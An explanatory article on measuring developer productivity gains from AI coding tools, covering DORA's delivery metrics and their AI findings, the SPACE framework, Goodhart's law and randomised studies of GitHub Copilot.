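# Measuring developer productivity gains with DORA, SPACE and telemetry metrics

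## What a productivity measure has to show

Developer productivity is the amount of useful software that programmers produce for the effort they put in. A car plant manager can divide the cars built by the hours worked, but software has no comparable unit of output. Two changes to a program can take equally long but differ greatly in value, and a good programmer sometimes solves a problem by deleting code. Researchers have studied productivity for decades without agreeing on one definition. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants (programs that write, explain or alter code on request) and found 187 different markers of productivity or a closely related concept. A typical study used about five.

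Companies want an answer anyway, because the tools cost money. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study of engineers at Microsoft, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) note that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on usage.

### From an idea to a customer

Most productivity measures count or time something on the path a software change takes through a company. For example, a ferry company's passengers might keep phoning to ask whether they can bring a dog, so someone suggests adding a pet option to the booking page. The idea may wait for weeks while managers decide whether they want it and a designer works out how it should look.

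A developer then creates a branch, a separate line of the company's code where she can work without disturbing anyone, and starts coding. She regularly saves snapshots of her work, called commits. When the pet option works, she opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring her changes into the shared code. Automated checks run on it, and in the review, colleagues go through it line by line and ask for corrections. Once the reviewers are happy and the checks pass, she merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the shared code. *About pull requests*, a help page from GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, gives these steps in the same order.

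Passengers don't see the change until deployment, when the company releases the new version into live use. Some companies deploy many times a day and others every few weeks. After deployment, a passenger with a dog still has to find the option and use it.

Telemetry is the time-stamped data that development tools record automatically, such as edits, reviews, merges and deployments. It covers nearly every step from the first commit onward. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft combines these records with build logs, calendars and outage reports across tens of thousands of developers. Telemetry is cheap once it exists, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It can show that a developer had less uninterrupted time this month, but not why, so Microsoft also runs surveys.

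A large gain on one coding task can turn into a small gain overall because coding takes up little of a developer's day. According to Houck and colleagues, an average developer spends only about 15% of the day writing new code, or 25–30% with testing and debugging included. They also cite a time saving of up to 56% from AI assistants on certain coding tasks. If a tool saved that much on all new code, it would free about 8% of the day. That is not an upper limit, because the time shares come from research published in 2023 and 2025, and tools that also test, debug and review code can affect more of the day.

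### Four things that go by one name

People use the word "productivity" for at least four quantities.

Activity is a count of work done, such as lines of code, commits or merged pull requests. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains* (2026) studies developers with disabilities who use the assistant GitHub Copilot. It counts commits, and it adds lines deleted to lines written because deleting is work too.

Time per task is how long a developer needs for a given piece of work. It belongs to the most popular category of marker in the review by Wittig and colleagues, but researchers measure it differently. Some use a clock, while others ask for a percentage estimate or a rating on a scale. The reviewers concluded that such results can usually be compared only by direction (faster or slower), not by size.

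Delivery is how quickly and reliably changes reach live use. The research programme DORA, for example, measures the time from commit to deployment and the share of deployments that cause failures (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*). Microsoft prefers to start timing earlier, when an idea is first planned. A team can merge code quickly and still deliver slowly if nobody is sure what to build or if every deployment needs a manager's approval.

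Value is what users or the company gain from the change. It is the quantity everyone cares about and the hardest to observe, because it arrives late and depends on many people besides the developer.

Developers can merge more pull requests without delivering more features, as an invented example shows. Suppose the ferry company's developers merge 40 pull requests a month, at about six working hours each, and together these produce four new features for passengers. The company buys an AI tool, and half a year later the developers merge 60 a month at four hours each. But the managers who choose the features still choose four a month, and the company still deploys on the first Monday of each month. Of the 20 extra pull requests, 12 tidy up old code that already worked and 8 fix mistakes in code the tool wrote.

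| | Before the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity: pull requests merged per month | 40 | 60 |
| Time per task: hours per pull request | 6 | 4 |
| Delivery: deployments per month | 1 | 1 |
| Value: new passenger features per month | 4 | 4 |

A manager who looks at the first row will report a 50% gain. One who looks at the last row will report none, and both have counted correctly. (The tidying might make next year's work easier, which would be real value that no row in the table captures.)

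Measures diverge in real cases too, sometimes on something that none of these four quantities covers. Houck and colleagues report that in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20%, while 78% of developers said they felt burned out. Cases like this are part of the argument for frameworks such as SPACE, which includes well-being among its five dimensions of productivity.

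### Proxies, targets and causes

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because it is easier to observe than the one that matters. The feature count in the table is a proxy for value. Proxies are unavoidable, and they work as long as they change together with what they stand for. They can stop doing so even when nobody cheats. Test coverage, the share of a program's code that its automated tests run, is a proxy for how thoroughly developers have tested it. The essay *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* points out that coverage can mislead when the worst bugs come from how the pieces fit together, since tests can run every line and still miss those bugs. Lines of code are a cruder proxy because a developer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones looks less productive. Merged pull requests are better, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who rely on them, warn that the count favours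 people who make small, frequent changes and can miss drawbacks such as added complexity.

Developers' own estimates are also proxies, and they tend to be too high. Among studies that set out to measure productivity directly, Wittig and colleagues found that 71% of results based on developers' perceptions favoured the AI tool, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean that nothing changed or that the tool made things worse.

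A measure becomes less informative when people gain by raising it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. An example from 2026 is Amazon's leaderboard, which ranked staff by how many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) they used in its internal AI tool. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relays a *Financial Times* report that employees ran trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told them that usage would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, the company later withdrew the leaderboard after the pointless usage had driven up its computing costs.

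Not every target backfires. David Manheim, who studies how metrics fail, argues in LeadDev's *Is Microsoft’s EngThrive framework immune to Goodhart’s Law?* (2026) that moderate pressure on a measure that roughly tracks the goal often helps. Problems come from strong pressure, such as tying the number to pay. At Microsoft, gaming a metric seems to have done some good. One organisation of about 4,000 developers gave new hires a trivial first task, such as fixing a typo, purely to shorten the time to their first pull request. That time improved by 30%, and over the following year those hires made 23% more pull requests than a control group. Houck and colleagues think that even a typo fix forces a newcomer to set up the machine and learn how the team reviews code. That sounds plausible, though the benefit was also measured by counting pull requests.

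It is also hard to tell how much of a change the tool caused and how much came from other things, which is known as the attribution problem. Suppose the ferry company merges 30% more pull requests in the summer after it buys an AI tool. In spring it also hired six graduates, who were slow in April but had become faster by July. A reorganisation moved a manager who used to delay reviews, and most of the summer's work was small, easy text changes for a new timetable. Because these changes could also have raised the number of merges, the tool may have caused anywhere from none to all of the increase.

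Comparing a tool's users with non-users doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because early adopters already differ from other developers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found this with Copilot CLI, a tool that carries out coding tasks from typed instructions. Engineers who had created two or more pull requests a week before the rollout had 34% higher odds of trying it than engineers who had created none. In a simple comparison, that existing lead would look like an effect of the tool. Wittig and colleagues classed 27 studies as measuring productivity directly, and only 15 of them discussed any such confounding factors alongside the results.

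Careful analysts can narrow the problem a good deal. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer with himself or herself, which removes any fixed differences between people. In weeks of heavy Copilot use, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks without it, at similar hours of coding and web browsing. The researchers then went after the rival explanations:

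- If engineers were slicing the same work into smaller pieces, the gain should show up mainly in small pull requests. It was steepest for those that touched seven or more files.
- If a team deadline drove both Copilot use and output, teammates' pull requests should have risen about as much. They rose by 1–2%.

Heilman and colleagues couldn't rule out that engineers use Copilot in weeks when their work is easier in ways that file counts don't capture, or when they feel unusually motivated. They say that only a randomised experiment could settle this, but they didn't run one because Copilot was already in wide use at Microsoft. Taking it away from some engineers would have disrupted their work, and it would have measured the effect of losing a tool instead of the benefit of having one.

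### Randomised trials and confidence intervals

A randomised trial assigns the tool to people or tasks by chance. The ferry company could flip a coin for each developer, or for each task, so that the same developer does some jobs with the tool and others without it. New hires, easy jobs and enthusiasts are then split roughly equally between the two groups, and a reorganisation halfway through affects both alike, so the group without the tool shows what would have happened anyway. However, randomisation only helps establish whether the tool caused a change in what the company measures. If the company counts pull requests, the trial gives a trustworthy answer about pull requests but does not make them a better measure of value.

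Chance still affects the result of a randomized trial, particularly a small one. Suppose 20 developers take part and the ten with the tool finish their tasks 12% faster. Assigning the developers at random again would have produced different groups and a somewhat different number. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. Research and Information Service's *Measures of Uncertainty* explains that the method used to calculate a 95% interval captures the true value in about 19 of 20 repetitions. If the interval here ran from 2% slower to 26% faster, it would include zero, so the company could not rule out that the tool did nothing, or that it made developers 25% faster. A finding of "no significant effect" often means that the trial was too small to tell. More developers or more tasks would narrow the range.

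A narrow confidence interval is easy to trust too much, because it accounts only for random sampling error. The standard error that Heilman and colleagues report gives a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 44% around their 40.5% estimate. The interval is narrow because they had more than 400,000 engineer-weeks of data, but no amount of extra data of the same kind would show whether the weeks of heavy use were also the weeks with easier work.

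Some studies instead give a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that adopters of command-line tools merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with a credible interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, they reran the analysis as though the tools had arrived in October 2025, three months before the real rollout. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%, which is close to the zero effect expected before the rollout.

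### Why AI laboratories need an answer

Much of the research at companies that build AI models consists of writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and interpreting the results. If AI tools speed up that research, better tools arrive sooner and may speed up the next round. The companies need a way to notice this early enough to adjust their safety work. Governments and independent researchers need one too, but they have less data because the telemetry belongs to the companies.

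All the difficulties above apply here too. Heavy use of a research assistant could be like an Amazon leaderboard on a larger scale. A jump in merged code shows more activity, but outsiders want to know about progress in AI, which also depends on computing power and on choosing the right experiments, and pull request counts measure neither of those.

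## DORA's delivery metrics and what they recorded as AI spread

DORA, the research programme behind the delivery metrics, studies how organisations build and release software. According to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026), every company that sells engineering dashboards computes those metrics, including Waydev, which Circei runs.

DX, another company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, traces the programme to a 2012 survey of more than 4,000 technology professionals, which the software firm Puppet ran with the help of the writer Gene Kim and the engineer Jez Humble. They published the first *State of DevOps* report a year later. (In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who keep it running share the job.) Kim, Humble and the researcher Nicole Forsgren built the later surveys under the name DevOps Research and Assessment, or DORA, which Google acquired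 in 2018.

In a foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Kim recalls that deployments used to involve hundreds of manual steps and often caused chaos, so some companies deployed only once a year. The early surveys suggested that small, frequent deployments were safer.

### How four metrics became five

DORA's researchers first looked for a single quantity, which they called IT performance, underlying four measures: deployment frequency, lead time for changes, mean time to recover and change fail rate. If it existed, teams that did well on one measure should tend to do well on the others. Harvey, who leads DORA at Google, recounts that change fail rate did not fit this pattern in 2014, so the researchers left it out of their first definition. From 2015 they used all four, the first two to measure throughput and the last two to measure stability.

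In 2023 DORA redefined recovery time to count only failures caused by a software change. The old definition also counted failures with an outside cause, such as a data centre outage. Suppose the ferry company has three bad deployments in a quarter and takes an hour to fix each, and a power cut takes its booking site offline for another nine hours. Its mean time to recover is three hours under the old definition (12 hours over four incidents) and one hour under the new one. A company that switched definitions that year could have reported a large improvement without recovering any faster.

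The fifth metric, deployment rework rate, came in 2024. The researchers suspected that change fail rate was really a proxy for how much work a team has to redo, so they began asking about that work directly. (The 2021 report had already called reliability the fifth metric. Harvey now considers this inaccurate, because reliability describes how well software runs and not how changes reach users. The label has stuck in places, and Circei still uses it.)

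The current definitions are as follows.

| Metric | Definition | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead time for changes | Time from the commit of a change to the moment it runs successfully in live use | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period, or the time from one deployment to the next | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time from the moment a deployment degrades the service to the moment the service works again | Throughput |
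| Change fail rate | Deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix, as a share of all deployments | Instability |
| Deployment rework rate | Unplanned deployments that fix a bug users have met, as a share of all deployments | Instability |

Recovery time now falls under throughput, though it used to count as a stability measure. Harvey explains that the 2023 definition brought it statistically closer to the other delivery metrics.

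The two instability metrics, change fail rate and rework rate, overlap but count different deployments. If a new version breaks a ferry company's booking page, that deployment raises the change fail rate, and the emergency fix an hour later raises the rework rate. An unplanned deployment to correct a wrong harbour address that passengers have complained about for weeks also raises the rework rate, but it doesn't raise the change fail rate because no deployment needed immediate intervention.

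### Two ways to misread the numbers

Lead time starts at a commit, so it leaves out any work done before that. Suppose a change to the booking page used to take a developer five days to code and two more to review and release. With an AI tool, she codes it in one day. Her colleagues use the tool too, so more pull requests are waiting for the same reviewers, and review and release now take three days.

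| Days | Before the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 5 | 1 |
| Review and release | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |
| Lead time, if she first commits when the coding is done | 2 | 3 |
| Lead time, if she first commits after one day | 6 | 3 |

The change reaches passengers three days sooner, but lead time rises 50% if the developer commits only when she finishes coding. If she makes her first commit after one day, and the company's dashboard measures from that commit, lead time halves. DORA's definition doesn't specify which commit to measure from when a change has several. A company that compares lead times before and after buying a tool therefore has to use the same starting point for both, and check that the tool hasn't changed when people commit.

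Failure rates are also easy to misread because they don't show how many failures occur. Suppose the company makes 100 deployments a month and 5% of them fail. With the tool, it makes 200 and 6% fail. The rate rises by one percentage point, but the number of failures passengers run into rises from 5 to 12. The company would have to cut the rate to 2.5% to get back to 5. If each failure lasts two hours, the monthly disruption grows from 10 hours to 24, and the team would have to recover from each of the 12 failures in 50 minutes to bring it back to 10. Whether seven extra failures are acceptable depends on what the 100 extra deployments contained, which none of the five metrics measures.

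Both of these changes are too small for one respondent to report in DORA's survey, where people choose from wide ranges. Two days and three days both fall in "between one day and one week", and 5% and 6% both fall in the range from 4% to 8%. Across thousands of respondents, small shifts still move some answers into a different range, so they can show up in an average. But a single team could easily miss both changes if it tracks itself with the Quick Check, a multiple-choice self-assessment that DORA updated to include rework rate in April 2026.

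The ranges better reflect the large differences between organisations. In 2025, 24% of respondents reported a lead time of less than a day, and 15% reported more than a month. About 16% said they deployed several times a day, and 24% said less than once a month.

### From performance tiers to team profiles

For years DORA sorted respondents into performance tiers, with "elite" at the top, and companies used the tiers as targets. The tiers came from cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents with similar answers. DORA ran the analysis on each year's answers, so the number of tiers and the boundaries between them could change from year to year, and a team could lose its elite status without getting slower. According to the episode notes for DX's *Mastering DORA metrics with Google's Nathen Harvey*, the elite group disappeared in 2022. The notes for a later DX episode mention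 its "reemergence".

The 2025 report replaced the tiers with seven profiles. DORA still used cluster analysis to form the groups, but only two of the eight factors it used, throughput and instability, concern delivery. The other six are team performance, product performance, individual effectiveness, time spent on valuable work, friction and burnout.

| Profile | Share of respondents | Typical pattern |
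| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundational challenges | 10% | Weak results, unstable software, high burnout |
| Legacy bottleneck | 11% | Regular updates, but unstable software and elevated burnout |
| Constrained by process | 17% | Stable software, inefficient processes, high burnout |
| High impact, low cadence | 7% | Strong products, low throughput, high instability |
| Stable and methodical | 15% | Good quality at a slow pace, low burnout |
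| Pragmatic performers | 20% | Fast and stable, average burnout |
| Harmonious high-achievers | 20% | Good results on delivery, product and well-being |

A manager can learn more from these profiles than from a single tier. Two teams with equally stable software might need different help if one is exhausted by its approval process. But the profiles also come from clustering, so another year's answers might produce different ones, and a team could struggle to follow its progress. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) remarks more generally that the changes DORA tries to capture are not always easy to grasp. DORA describes the profile names as an interpretation of the data and says the most useful comparison is between an application's current and earlier results. It also published the full spread of answers for each metric, so a team can see where it stands without a label.

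DORA takes the two best profiles, which cover 40% of respondents, as evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. These profiles show that a team can have both, but not that a team which speeds up will stay stable, because good teams may be fast and stable for the same reasons, such as thorough automated tests. DORA also cites the "high impact, low cadence" teams as a warning about speed without stability, which is strange because it describes those teams as slow. The AI results are a better test of the claim, because AI can make a team write code faster without improving its tests.

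### What DORA found about AI

In its 2024 report, DORA estimated 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability for every 25% increase in AI adoption, figures that the 2025 report repeats. This disappointed people who expected AI to speed up delivery. But respondents who used more AI also reported higher individual productivity and better code. Kim began calling this the "DORA 2024 anomaly".

For the 2025 report, DORA collected 4,867 survey responses between 13 June and 21 July and interviewed 78 people. Ninety percent of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours on their most recent working day. Most had used it through chat windows and code completion, and 61% had never let an AI agent make changes in the background. The findings therefore describe an earlier way of working than many developers use now.

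DORA measured AI adoption with three questions about the previous three months: how much people relied on AI at work, how often they turned to it when they met a problem, and how much they trusted the quality of its output. The answers were correlated, so DORA combined them into one score. It then compared people with different scores whose traits, environment and work processes were similar, as far as the survey could establish.

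The person with the higher score reported higher throughput, which reversed the 2024 finding. Instability was higher too, as it had been the year before. Individual effectiveness, code quality, product performance and time spent on valuable work were all higher, while burnout and friction were about the same. (The widely copied figures of 21% more tasks and 98% more merged pull requests come from the vendor Faros, not from DORA.)

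These differences were small. DORA expressed them in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average, and its chart of the results goes only to 0.20. If answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical respondent from 50th place in a line of 100 to about 46th. Harvey told TechTarget that it was "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement". The chart appears to rank the outcomes by size, with instability second after individual effectiveness and throughput seventh, so the rise in instability was probably somewhat larger than the rise in throughput.

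DORA reported that throughput fell in 2024 and rose in 2025. The change of sign is interesting, but the sizes can't be compared, because DORA changed both how it measured the outcomes and the units it reported them in, and didn't follow the same people. DORA's explanation is that the models had improved, developers had learned which jobs to hand over, and organisations had had a year to rearrange their work. That is probably true in part, but the survey data can't be used to separate those effects from the changes in method. DORA also says that its data are not well suited to explaining why throughput recovered while instability did not.

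DORA found that unstable delivery went with worse products and more burnout, however much people used AI. Some engineers argue that instability matters less with AI, because a team that can write a fix in minutes can tolerate more failures. DORA looked for signs that instability did less damage among heavy AI users than among light ones, and found none.

### Why some teams gain more than others

DORA's main conclusion in 2025 was that AI amplifies what a team already has, so strong teams improve and struggling teams see their problems grow (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). In one example from the report, Adidas ran a pilot among its nearly one thousand developers. Teams that could test and release their own part of the system independently reported gains of 20% to 30% in commits, pull requests and feature delivery. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central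 business software, where feedback came slowly, saw little or no benefit. Some of the measured gain is in activity rather than delivery, but the contrast fits the ferry company's problem above, since faster coding helps less when the work then waits in a queue.

To find out what separates such teams, the researchers put 15 candidate practices into the survey and looked for those that went with a larger difference between heavy and light AI users. Seven passed:

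- a clear and well-communicated policy on AI
- good internal data
- internal data that AI tools can reach
- strong version control, meaning careful use of the records of past changes
- work in small batches
- a focus on users
- a good internal platform, meaning shared tools for building and releasing software

Small batches are probably the easiest of these to connect to instability. An AI tool can produce a thousand lines as readily as fifty, and a reviewer is more likely to miss a fault in the thousand. Still, a search through 15 candidates can turn up a few by chance, and the way to check is to repeat the search on new respondents. DORA promised to keep validating the model, but there was no 2026 survey, which would have been the obvious opportunity.

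### Can a survey measure delivery?

DORA's respondents estimate from memory what percentage of changes caused trouble and how long recovery "generally" takes, and many of them work for organisations too large for anyone to know this first-hand. The wording also adds some noise, because DORA says its delivery measurements apply to a single application or service, but the question about deployment frequency asks how often "your organization" deploys.

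DORA responds that precision isn't always necessary, since teams generally know whether their delivery is getting better or worse. That is reasonable for a team meeting, but it is a weaker defence of a survey meant to detect differences of a tenth of a standard deviation. Random memory errors mostly make such differences harder to detect, but systematic errors can create false ones. More than 80% of respondents believed that AI had made them more productive, and such beliefs can be wrong, as METR found when it compared developers' perceived and measured speed in trials of AI tools.

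The adoption score makes this worse because it includes trust. A developer whose AI tool keeps producing broken code will trust it less and get a lower score. High adopters therefore tend to be people who have had good experiences with AI, which builds part of the association between adoption and good outcomes into the score. An enthusiast might also rate everything at work a little more generously. Neither problem easily explains the rise in instability, though, because enthusiasm should make delivery look more stable. The rise in instability is therefore more believable than the rise in throughput.

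Even if respondents answered accurately, the survey couldn't establish whether AI caused the differences in delivery. Companies with modern systems may adopt AI sooner and also deliver faster, while a team with fragile old software may adopt AI to try to fix it. DORA adjusts for differences it considers important, but it can adjust only for what it asked about, and one survey can't show which came first. In 2025 the researchers announced that they would describe their results as comparisons rather than effects, and Google Cloud asks teams to treat DORA's findings as hypotheses and replicate them in their own setting. Yet the 2025 report's executive summary says that AI adoption "now improves" throughput, and the axis of its main chart is labeled "estimated effect".

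In KubeFM's *Why Better Metrics Do Not Guarantee Better Delivery* (2026), Harvey argues that companies that turn the metrics into targets should instead improve the conditions behind the numbers and measure each application separately. A company can quickly raise its deployment frequency by splitting every release in two, without making any difference that customers would notice.

### 2026 without a survey

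In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still suggesting what visitors to its website could do while waiting for the 2026 survey. Around the start of September 2026, it announced that it would not run a survey that year or publish a new *State of AI-assisted Software Development*. Circei describes this as a pause and reports that the team wants to do more interviews and observation and to work faster than a yearly cycle allows. *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, a newsletter interview by Coelho (2026), calls it Google's decision to no longer run the annual survey, which sounds more final.

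There are no 2026 estimates to compare with those of 2024 and 2025, but DORA did publish a report on the return on investment from AI in May. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it describes a J-curve, in which productivity dips for the first one to three months after adoption and then climbs. If that is right, a company that compares its second month with the tool to the month before it bought it could cancel a tool that was about to raise productivity. A company could also use the J-curve to excuse a tool that doesn't work, so it helps to decide in advance how long to wait for an improvement.

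DORA's shorter articles that year dealt with problems that appear late or not at all in its five metrics, such as the time developers spend checking AI output and the loss of their skills. Another article, in June, warned companies against rewarding staff for how many tokens they use.

Circei thinks the main loss is a neutral benchmark, because any competent team can compute its own deployment frequency but can't see thousands of other organisations measured in the same way. He admits that vendors like his own now provide such benchmarks and have an interest in the results. DORA's neutrality had limits too, since Google sells AI coding tools and the 2025 report had several tiers of sponsors. But DORA published its questions, and it reported rising instability two years in a row, though that finding was unlikely to help sell AI tools.

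The vendors' own data point to similar worries. DX's *AI in engineering*, which discusses its data from the second quarter of 2026, says that AI now writes more than half of merged code and that developers report saving more time every quarter. It also raises concerns about pull request size, developers' confidence in their changes and how often those changes fail.

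## SPACE and the studies of GitHub Copilot

DORA's metrics cover the path from a commit to live use, which leaves out much of what developers do all day. Nicole Forsgren, one of DORA's founders, later helped to write a broader framework. In *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021), she and five co-authors from Microsoft and the University of Victoria argue that no single number can capture productivity. They reject five beliefs as myths:

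- Productivity is all about activity. In fact, developers may make more commits because they work longer hours to get around bad tools or poor planning.
- Productivity is only about individuals. A developer who never reviews anyone else's code can look fast while colleagues wait.
- One metric can tell a company everything.
- Only managers benefit from productivity measures. Developers use them too, for example to find out when in the day they work best.
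- Productivity depends only on tools and systems. Mentoring and morale also matter, but logs rarely show them.

The name SPACE comes from the initials of five dimensions. The table gives one example measure for each.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example measure | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction and well-being | How content and healthy developers are | Developers' satisfaction with the code reviews they have to do | Individual |
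| Performance | Whether the software does its job | Share of the time that the service is running | System |
| Activity | Counts of work done | Number of commits | Individual |
| Communication and collaboration | How well people share knowledge and work together | How easily people can find documentation | Team |
| Efficiency and flow | Progress without interruptions or delays | Number of times work passes from one person to another | Team |

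The individual level concerns one person, the team level a group that works together, and the system level the whole path work takes through the company. A change can help at one level and hurt at another. In InfoQ's *SPACE, a New Framework to Understand and Measure Developer Productivity*, Forsgren describes a team that promised to respond to every pull request within an hour. The reviews interrupted developers' coding, so they began to ignore pull requests for a few hours at a time. Managers then switched on alerts for everyone, and people grew tired of the alerts.

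Forsgren and colleagues recommend a handful of measures from at least three dimensions, including at least one measure based on developers' own reports of their experience. A company that already counts commits gains little by adding pull requests and coding time, because all three measure activity. The measures should also be in tension with each other. If a team tracks both the speed and the quality of its reviews, it will notice when one improves while the other gets worse.

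### Two companies, one framework, opposite verdicts

SPACE is a guide for choosing measures, but it has no rule for combining them. Suppose the ferry company and a rival buy the same AI tool, and the same things happen at both.

| Measure | Dimension | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers who say they are happy with their tools | Satisfaction | 60% | 75% |
| Merged pull requests per month | Activity | 40 | 60 |
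| Working hours per pull request | Efficiency | 6 | 4 |
| Developers who say interruptions disrupt their work | Efficiency | 30% | 45% |
| Outages per month | Performance | 2 | 4 |
| Reviews that contain a useful comment | Communication | 70% | 50% |

The ferry company tracks the first three measures and declares the tool a success, while its rival tracks the last three and cancels the contract. Both followed the SPACE advice, since each covered three dimensions and included a survey question.

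Tracking all six wouldn't settle the matter either, because someone would still have to decide how many extra outages are worth 20 extra pull requests. That depends on what an outage costs and what the pull requests contain. Before it buys the tool, a company can at least choose its measures and write down which results would count as failure, since it would otherwise be easy to find three dimensions that improved and call the tool a success.

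Margaret-Anne Storey, a co-author of SPACE, acknowledged in an interview with Gergely Orosz for his newsletter, *The Pragmatic Engineer*, that companies find the framework broad and hard to apply, and that many fall back on counting pull requests. The interview was about a successor called DevEx (short for developer experience), which concentrates on what slows developers down and recommends starting with surveys. Forsgren, who also worked on DevEx, says this is practical because people can answer questions now, while a company usually needs one to three years to clean and check its system data.

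DevEx also came from people with a commercial interest in it. Abi Noda runs the vendor DX, Michaela Greiler was its head of research, and Storey and Forsgren advised it. Orosz disclosed that he was an investor and adviser too. DX later published DX Core 4, which merges DORA, SPACE and DevEx under four headings: speed, effectiveness, quality and business impact. The advice may well be good, but a company that follows it is likely to need something DX sells.

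### Accepted suggestions and the feeling of productivity

Researchers have studied GitHub Copilot with surveys, a timed task, random allocation and telemetry, so it shows how much the choice of measure matters. Most of these researchers had ties to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The studies published before 2025, and the experiments run in 2022 and 2023 but published later, tested an earlier form of Copilot that suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed. Newer versions can carry out whole tasks.

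In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub, studied which usage data correlated with feeling productive. In early 2022 they emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot before its public release, and matched 2,047 responses to telemetry. They took the questions from SPACE. Eleven statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", covered every dimension except activity, which they thought telemetry measured better. A twelfth asked directly about productivity, and they averaged all twelve answers to get each person's score.

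The best predictor of that score was the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown to developers that they accepted, which averaged 27%. Its correlation with the score was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 1,780 responses, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.20 to 0.28. The relationship is therefore real but weak, and the acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

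Ziegler and colleagues expected the survival of accepted code to be a better predictor, since a suggestion that someone accepts and then deletes has wasted time. But the share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with the score. They think a rough suggestion can still be a useful template. It might save a developer more effort than a perfect line that was obvious anyway.

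The study can't establish that Copilot made anyone faster. It had no control group, its data covered only about 12% of those invited, and both the score and the decision to accept a suggestion may reflect how much someone likes AI. Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 25 participants liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster with it. They also explain that a vendor could inflate the acceptance rate by splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other, which would turn one acceptance into two without helping anybody.

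Despite these limits, *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) treats acceptance data as "strong evidence" that Copilot greatly affects productivity, partly because the data correlate with survey responses. A correlation among people who had all chosen to use the tool doesn't justify that conclusion.

### One small web server, against the clock

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues measured speed directly. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers and randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write the same simplified web server in JavaScript. The researchers timed each participant from opening the assignment until the code first passed all 12 automated tests. Faster workers earned more, up to $160 for finishing within half an hour.

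Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% interval runs from 21% to 89%, so the true saving in this setting could have been modest or very large. One reason for the wide range is that only 35 people in each group completed both the task and the survey. Dropout also weakens the randomisation a little, because the people who stayed may differ between the groups. More people dropped out of the group without Copilot, and if they were mostly slow workers, the study understates the gain.

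Vendors and journalists have often repeated the 55.8% figure without giving the confidence interval or describing the task. The task suited Copilot unusually well because it was new, short and precisely specified, and Copilot had learned from public code that included many similar programs. Participants didn't have to understand a company's old software, agree on what to build or wait for a reviewer. Peng and colleagues didn't assess code quality beyond the tests.

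Other timed trials found smaller gains. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python. Those with an AI assistant were 42.3% faster on average. In Google's own trial, which used a more realistic task, the gain was about 21%, according to Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?*.

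### Random access at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments in which developers used Copilot in their ordinary jobs. Their employers had run the experiments to decide whether to adopt it. Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture gave a random group access and withheld it from the rest for several months. An anonymous electronics manufacturer gave everyone access, but in random order over about six weeks.

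The researchers counted completed pull requests per week. The intervals in the table follow from their standard errors.

| Company | Experiment | Developers analysed | Increase among adopters | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | 1,521 | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | Jul – Dec 2023 | 316 | 18% | −19% to 55% |
| Manufacturer | Sept – Oct 2023 | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to 138% |
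| Combined | | 4,867 | 26% | 6% to 46% |

(DORA's 2025 survey also had 4,867 responses, which is a coincidence.)

The combined figure gives more weight to more precise estimates. The manufacturer supplied more than 60% of the developers, but its estimate gets only about 6% of the weight because the difference in access between its developers lasted just a few weeks. Microsoft's estimate gets about 64%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* cautions in the abstract of its journal version that results vary across experiments.

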